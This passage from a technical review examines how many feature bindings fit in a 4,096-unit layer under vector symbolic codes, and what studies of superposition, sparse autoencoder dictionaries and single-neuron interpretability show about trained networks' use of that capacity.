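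For sums of bindings, they bound the error in the squared length of the activity vector, which measures how many bindings it contains. To keep the error within a fraction ε for k bindings, it is enough that the width is proportional to

(1/ε²) log³(k/(εq)).

Symbols may occur in any number of bindings, as both fillers and roles. For independent vectors, (1/ε²) log(1/q) dimensions would be enough. The extra logarithms come from the dependence between bindings that share parts, and binding b symbols instead of two raises the power of the logarithm from 3 to b + 1. The bound is for estimating a length, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the fillers can be read.

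Clarkson and colleagues give such a guarantee for a code that rounds each entry of the sum to +1 or −1. The code's width is proportional to k log(m/q), for k bindings and a list of m symbols, and it lets us test whether a given binding is present. Fillers and roles must come from separate lists, and each role may have only one filler, though different roles may share a filler. *HoloByte* (2026) binds bytes of text to positions by rotating their vectors, and derives a width that depends in the same way on k and the logarithm of the list length.

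We have to add all the vectors before rounding. If we round after each addition, an entry of the first vector agrees with the final result with probability 1/2 + 1/2^k, where k is the number of vectors. For ten vectors that is 50.1 percent, hardly better than chance.

These results all assume that the set of bindings is chosen independently of the random vectors. If the same vectors must work for every possible set of k bindings, the sufficient width again grows as k². Thomas and colleagues show that a coherence below 1/(2k) is enough to recover the filler of every role in any structure with k bindings.

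### Measured capacity

Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, measured the constants that such bounds leave unspecified. For each architecture, they made a lookup list of 1,000 random vectors and added up between 2 and 50 vectors or bound pairs. For pairs, they unbound each vector in turn and chose the closest one on the list. They tried widths up to 1,156, repeating each test ten times, to find the smallest width at which the lookup was right 99 percent of the time.

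The last column of the table scales their 15-pair results up to 4,096 units. This assumes that capacity is proportional to width, as it roughly was in the tested range.

| Vectors and binding | Width for 15 vectors | Width for 15 pairs | Pairs in 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, elementwise product | 470 | 490 | 125 |
| Signs, elementwise product, sum rounded to signs | 790 | 780 | 79 |
| Real numbers, circular convolution | 510 | 520 | 118 |
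| Angles, added together | 330 | 340 | 181 |
| Sparse on-off units, segments shifted | 320 | 410 | 150 |
| Sparse on-off units, whole vector shifted | 320 | 570 | 108 |

Elementwise multiplication and convolution change the required width by a few percent, which supports the argument that bound pairs behave like new random vectors. Shifting sparse patterns increases the width by 28 percent for segments and 78 percent for whole vectors.

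The results for sign vectors also match the theory closely. When we read one of k pairs, the correct filler scores 1 on average and wrong fillers average 0, with a variance of about k/d. For a list of 1,000 fillers and an error rate of 1 percent, a normal approximation gives a required width of about 33 units per pair, or 494 for 15 pairs. Rounding a long sum to signs should raise the required width by a factor of π/2, about 1.57, and the measured factor is 1.59.

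Schlegel and colleagues compare codes by number of dimensions, but a dimension can take more memory in one code than in another. An angle needs more precision than a sign, so needing fewer dimensions doesn't mean that the angle code uses less memory. In a separate test with sums of ten vectors, they found that the lookup list can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions at the same accuracy.

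A more recent experiment, *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), uses the same 99 percent standard for pairs and again finds that capacity increases with width. It also tests a harder task, in which a network receives the product of three vectors and has to identify all three. The network can reliably search 10.9 × d^1.56 combinations. At d = 4,096, that is about 4.7 million combinations, or 168 candidates for each vector.

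### A million possible bindings in 4,096 units

Let the example layer use random sign vectors for a thousand fillers and a thousand roles, with at most one filler in each role. How many of the million bindings it can hold at once depends on what the lookup has to find out:

| What the lookup has to do | Bindings at once |
|---|---|
| Find the filler of a known role, with a 1 percent chance of error for each | about 124 |
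| Find the fillers of all the filled roles, with a 1 percent chance of any error | about 77 |
| Find which of the million bindings are present, with a 1 percent chance of any error | about 46 |
| Read every binding to within 0.5, for every possible set | 4 |

The first three figures treat the interference as normally distributed. With 124 bindings, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The correct filler scores about 1, while the highest score among the 999 wrong fillers is typically about 0.56, so the lookup seldom returns a wrong filler.

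If the filled roles are unknown, we have to test all million bindings, and a threshold of about 0.6 works best. Random directions allow 26 features with a guaranteed margin of 0.5. The limit of 46 is higher because it uses the better threshold and a less cautious estimate of the error. Plate's fitted formula for convolution gives about 40 pairs at the same standard, though he fitted it to at most 14 pairs. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) stays well below such limits. It assumes that a working memory with 10,000 dimensions holds at most ten vectors, partly because human short-term memory has a similar limit.

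The lookup needs memory outside the layer. The 2,000 filler and role vectors have about 8.2 million entries in total, and identifying one filler takes a thousand inner products. Using an unrelated direction for each of the million filler-role pairs would require storing 4.1 billion entries.

Using the lookup at each level makes nested structures easier to decode. Plate stored "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" in 512 units and extracted the eater in a single step. Mark, the correct answer, scored 0.27, barely ahead of Paul at 0.23. If we first extract the inner sentence and replace it with the clean version from the list, the eater is as easy to identify as in "Mark ate the fish", where Mark scored 0.62 and the next best person 0.47. This requires the list to contain the inner sentence as a separate item.

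An alternative to storing bindings is to store the parts as separate features and have a later unit detect when both are present. Li and colleagues show that this needs no more width than reading the features themselves when the list of features is long enough. But it brings back the binding problem, because a red circle and a blue square together would also activate a unit for "red and square".

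With a thousand roles, separate slots of four six-level units each would store a filler in every role without error, more than the 124 that elementwise binding can hold. But slots take up units even when empty. With a million possible roles, slots would need four million units, while elementwise binding could still hold about 124 fillers in 4,096 units, as long as the readout was given the roles to check.

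## How much of this capacity do working networks use?

The capacities calculated so far are for codes that people designed to store features. A trained network learns its own code, and it also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. A layer that represents "red" and "circle", for example, may have to compute whether both are present and pass the result to the next layer.

### Why computing takes more units than storing

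Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a layer can compute far fewer features than it can store. In their main example, each new feature is the AND of two existing ones, so it is present only if both of them are. The same architecture must be able to compute any list of M such ANDs, and its parameters (weights and biases) determine which list. The limit comes from counting the lists:

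- A list of m features has about m²/2 pairs, so there are about (m²/2)^M ordered lists of M pairs.
- Each list needs its own parameter values, because two networks with the same architecture and parameters give the same outputs.
- The parameters must therefore contain about M log₂(m²/2) bits. This is at least M log₂ M, because M can't exceed the number of pairs.
- A network with a fixed number of layers, each d units wide, has a number of weights proportional to d². If each weight has a fixed number of bits, M can be at most proportional to d²/log d.

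The weights between two layers of 4,096 units form a matrix with 16.8 million entries, or 134 million bits at 8 bits each. Specifying which two of a million features an AND combines takes about 39 bits, so the matrix can specify at most about 3.5 million ANDs as an ordered list, or 7.7 million if the order of the list doesn't matter. A layer of 4,096 units has room for far more directions, at least 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps below 0.2. That number doesn't depend on the weights, but a later unit can use a feature only if its weights specify how to read it.

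The limit has the same form if the network may make mistakes on a fixed share of inputs, as long as the share is below one half. Shi and colleagues point out that this share counts only inputs that contain exactly one of the listed pairs. They also note that the limit applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, so a particular list may need far fewer parameters.

### Circuits that share neurons

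The list of all pairs is an extreme case because nothing has to specify which pairs are on it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, built a layer that computes the AND of every pair. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from each feature in a random subset and a bias of −1, followed by a ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, we average the neurons connected to both. If both features are active and no others are, each of these neurons outputs 1. If only one of the two is active, they output 0, except for the few that are also connected to another active feature.

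Every pair shares the same neurons, so if few features are active, the number of neurons needed grows only as the eighth power of log m. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features, so the result describes how the number of neurons grows but doesn't give a practical network size.

If the input features are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √m, so d units can handle about d² input features. In a deep network, however, small errors in one layer can grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with error-correction layers, which reduce the interference. The correction works only for up to about d^(3/2) features, so a network of width d can imitate a circuit of about that width. For 4,096 units, this is 262,144 features if we ignore constants and logarithms.

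If k features are active in each layer of the circuit, the required width is proportional to m^(2/3)k². For k = 64, k² alone is 4,096, so by this formula the example layer cannot hold a wide circuit.

Adler and Shavit's construction improves on d^(3/2). It computes any list of M ANDs with about √M log M units, which is close to their lower limit, and its outputs are exact, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. For features that occur in few ANDs, the method assigns each AND a random set of units, called an output channel. Each of the two input features adds 1 to every unit in the channel, so subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU leaves the channel on only if both are present. A later step removes the weak activity where channels overlap. The basic construction assumes at most two active features, and extending it to k multiplies the width by about k2^k log m, which is impractical for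 k = 64.

### Does training find such circuits?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Experiments on small networks give some evidence that it can. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of sparse features, and it shared neurons between features instead of using two for each. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found output channels in two-layer networks trained on pairwise ANDs.

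In another experiment, a network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but only when the target included a linear mixture of the features. Shi and colleagues describe this experiment by Braun and colleagues (2025), in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network's error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had added the mixture to the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it.

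Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean target and found that the result depended on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. But the outputs were too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

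### Superposition in small trained networks

The evidence that training produces superposition at all began with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of feature strengths. A strength is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list x into a smaller number of hidden units, and the same matrix, transposed, reconstructs it:

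h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, and the researchers could weight some features more heavily in that error. The columns of W are the feature directions. The model represents a feature if its column has a length close to 1, and has dropped the feature if the length is close to 0.

In one experiment, the model had 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. When all features were always active, it represented the five most important ones along perpendicular directions and did not represent the other 15. As the features became sparser, the model also represented less important ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A model without the ReLU represented only the top five, regardless of sparsity.

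The difference comes from interference. Representing one more feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to the others. In a linear model, the interference always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions are full. A ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Sparse features are rarely active together, so sharing dimensions adds little error.

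To measure how many features fit, the researchers trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units. They calculated each feature's share of a dimension, which is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. The shares clustered at values that match simple geometric shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
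| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

The triangle is the three-colour code. Even the densest of these shapes has fewer than three features per dimension, while a million features in 4,096 units would be about 244 per dimension. Doubling the hidden units only doubled the number of features, although the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A likely reason is that each feature has a fixed chance of being active, so a model that represents twice as many features also has, on average, twice as many active at once. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

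### Wider models and more features

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same kind of model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow models, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost no length, although nothing distinguished the features beforehand. As the width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature. The models always represented more features than they had units, and the number of features per unit peaked near the width at which all the features were first represented.

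If k is the average number of active features, the width at which the model represents all m features grows as

k log(m/k).

Sparse recovery requires a width of the same form, although the toy model has only a ReLU readout. In the toy model, dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while keeping it adds loss through interference, which shrinks as the width grows. The two losses are similar at the critical width. The critical width is larger if some features occur much more often than others, because frequent features take up more space.

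For a million features with 64 active, k log(m/k) is about 618, though the rule leaves out a constant factor. Well above the critical width, the total squared error in Guo and colleagues' model is about

(2/3)(k²/d) ln(m/k).

With 4,096 units this is 6.4, while the total squared strength of the active features is about 85. By this estimate, a network like the toy model could represent the whole list in the example layer and lose about 7.5 percent of the signal. That figure is an average, so individual features could still exceed a given error margin.

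In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used similar models to explain why larger language models make better predictions. They adjusted the training rule to control how many features a model kept. When the model kept only the most frequent features, the error depended on how often the dropped ones occurred. When it kept nearly all of them, the error fell as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the average squared overlap between directions in d dimensions is about 1/d.

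They then examined four families of open language models and reported that these also keep nearly all their features in superposition. Shi and colleagues report that the fitted loss falls as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The features were tokens, and their directions were the rows of the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activity into a score for each possible next token. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions has about 12 tokens per dimension.

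This is direct evidence that a language model represents more things than it has dimensions, each with its own direction. But the number of tokens was known in advance, and the measurement doesn't show how many other features the earlier layers hold. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so this value doesn't show that training produced an unusually good arrangement. A similar exponent doesn't prove that overlaps cause the loss, since other parts of the network also change with width.

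### Learned dictionaries compared with random codes

Borobia and colleagues compared directions from real models with random ones. They analysed 40 published matrices, 24 of which contained the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders. The other 16 came from LFM2.5-350M, a small language model. Each of their columns is the direction in which one neuron writes to the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The 40 matrices had 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension.

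For each matrix, the researchers calculated the lowest average squared interference that any linear readout could achieve. This depends on a number called the leverage of each direction, which plays the same role as its share of a dimension. If A is the matrix whose columns are the directions a_i, the leverage of feature i is

h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i.

The leverages add up to d, and the smallest sum of squared interference in the readout of feature i is 1/h_i − 1. In the three-colour code each leverage is 2/3, so this minimum is 1/2, the sum of two squared overlaps of 1/4 each. The average interference reaches the Welch bound exactly when all leverages are equal, so any excess above the bound measures how unevenly the features share the space.

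All 40 matrices had more interference than random codes of the same shape. They exceeded the bound by 0.55 to 20.2 percent, compared with at most 0.05 percent for the random codes. The excess varied more with the layer than with dictionary size. In Qwen3-8B, it was 20.2 percent at layer 17 but 1.8 percent at the last layer. In Pythia-160m, dictionaries with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 entries per dimension had almost the same excess, about 7 percent.

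Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features must be active before at least one of them is certain to be unreadable by any linear readout with a threshold. The number was between 13 and 45 for the published matrices, 4 to 40 fewer than for the matching random codes. This is a worst case for a single feature, so most features may remain readable when many more are active.

Training an autoencoder might produce uneven directions whatever the input. To check this, the researchers compared two sets of autoencoders that EleutherAI had trained in the same way, one on the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy with random weights. For the random copy, the excess was only 0.38 to 0.65 percent. It was higher for the trained model in all ten layers tested. So the unevenness comes from what the model learned, at least in this small model.

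These results don't show that networks waste their capacity. A 20 percent excess in squared interference makes a typical overlap only about 10 percent larger. The average also counts all pairs of features equally, but an overlap causes interference only when one of the two is active. If a network gives similar directions to features with related meanings, their leverages could be uneven even though the arrangement is useful. Borobia and colleagues' calculation uses only the directions, so it can't test this explanation.

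A result near the bound also doesn't show that a code is good. A dictionary that contains several copies of every coordinate axis, with all its leverages equal, meets the bound exactly, but no readout can tell the copies apart.

The dictionary directions also belong to the autoencoder, not to the network. Splitting one of the network's features into several entries, or including entries that are never active, changes the leverages of all the other entries without changing what the network computes. The 16 matrices from LFM2.5-350M avoid this problem because they are part of the network, but they describe its neurons, and a neuron need not correspond to one feature.

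Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks for which they knew the true features. The main runs used twice as many on-off features as units. For each network, they measured on a continuous scale how many features could be active before a linear readout with a threshold failed for the worst feature. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error reached 4.5 active features with 50 units and 10.5 with 400, compared with 3.2 and 8.9 for random codes. Their advantage over random codes fell from 42 to 18 percent as the networks grew. Networks trained on squared error did much worse than random codes, and some features became unreadable as soon as two were active. As in the experiment with 100 ReLUs, the loss made more difference than the number of units.

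### Why a dictionary's size is not a feature count

Designers choose how many entries a sparse autoencoder has, so that number doesn't show how many features a layer has. Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,100 to 65,500 entries for the same 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160m. The autoencoders for the random copy of SmolLM2-135M each had 36,864 entries, although that network had learned nothing.

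The number of entries can exceed the number of features because several entries may stand for one feature, and some may correspond to nothing in the network. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on those tests therefore doesn't show that the network uses the directions.

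The number can also be too low. According to Adler and Shavit, Anthropic's researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet but thought the full set was quite likely orders of magnitude larger.

A feature that we can read reliably may still play no part in what the network does. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. For a million input features, that would add 500 billion readable features that nobody trained the layer to compute. They suggest that this may explain why researchers can train readouts for arbitrary combinations of concepts in language models. To count the features a network uses, we would have to change each one and observe the effect on the output.

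### What single neurons mean

Researchers first suspected superposition because many neurons responded to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they misread this evidence. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, but with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

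For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

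More systematic studies followed in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to unrelated inputs with the same output. It adds the name "John" both when the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

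This is good evidence that a neuron's effect on a given input is usually easy to describe. It is weaker evidence that each neuron has a single purpose, because a neuron could add different concepts in different contexts. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

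*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable units with concise descriptions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises their test on a Qwen model, which selects parts of each layer to process each token. The selected parts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of these for each token, the model's loss rose by just 2.9 percent.

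The blog post's own test covered 23 open models and allowed the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, the number needed per token was about twenty times as high. This increase matters because a linear readout is limited mainly by the number of features active at once.

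### Clear neurons and crowded dimensions

Whether a neuron responds to more than one feature is a separate question from how many features the network represents per dimension. In the redness and roundness code, for example, both neurons respond to both features, although there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that such mixed neurons can arise from random starting weights even when every feature could have its own neuron.

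Conversely, neurons with clear meanings don't rule out superposition. A neuron can hold two features, one at each pole, like the opposite pairs in the toy models. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream even when every neuron has a single meaning. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the same width as the example layer. With 112 neurons per dimension, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers share one space.

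The stream doesn't necessarily hold 458,752 features, since many neurons may write the same concept and some concepts may need several neurons. But if most neurons have separate meanings, the stream must represent many more features than it has dimensions. Evidence that individual neurons have clear meanings would then strengthen the case for superposition in the residual stream and weaken it for the neurons.

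The crowding also affects the connections between neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. Unrelated features can then appear strongly connected because their directions happen to overlap. Such a connection may have no effect if the two features never occur together.

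### Bindings in trained networks

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2019) tested whether trained networks store structures as sums of products of fillers and roles. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector. They fitted a tensor product code to these vectors and checked whether the original network could still decode the sequence from the fitted version. The fit was very good for networks trained to reproduce sequences of digits. For four models trained on natural sentences, a plain sum of word vectors fit almost as well as codes that also represented word order or grammar.

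Their method adds a linear map that turns the full tensor product into a vector of the network's own width. A good fit shows that each item contributes a vector that depends on both the item and its role, and that the network adds these vectors. It doesn't show that the network uses as many dimensions as the full tensor product, because elementwise multiplication and circular convolution are also linear maps of that product.

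Transformers have less need to put a whole structure into one vector, because they keep a separate vector for every token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that language models mark which entity belongs with which attribute by adding matching vectors to both, rather than by taking a tensor product.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models retrieve such pairs, for example when answering "Who loves pie?" after reading "Ann loves pie". In nine models, they found three mechanisms working together. One uses the pair's position in the list, one uses the word "pie", and one points directly to "Ann". The position-based mechanism became unreliable in the middle of long lists. These results show that language models bind words to one another, but not that they use Smolensky's code.

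Readouts alone can't show that a network uses a tensor product code, because a wide random layer makes conjunctions of filler and role properties readable without any training. Evidence for the code would have to show that replacing the filler or the role in a stored vector changes the network's later behaviour as the code predicts. McCoy and colleagues' decoding test does something similar for whole vectors in small recurrent networks.
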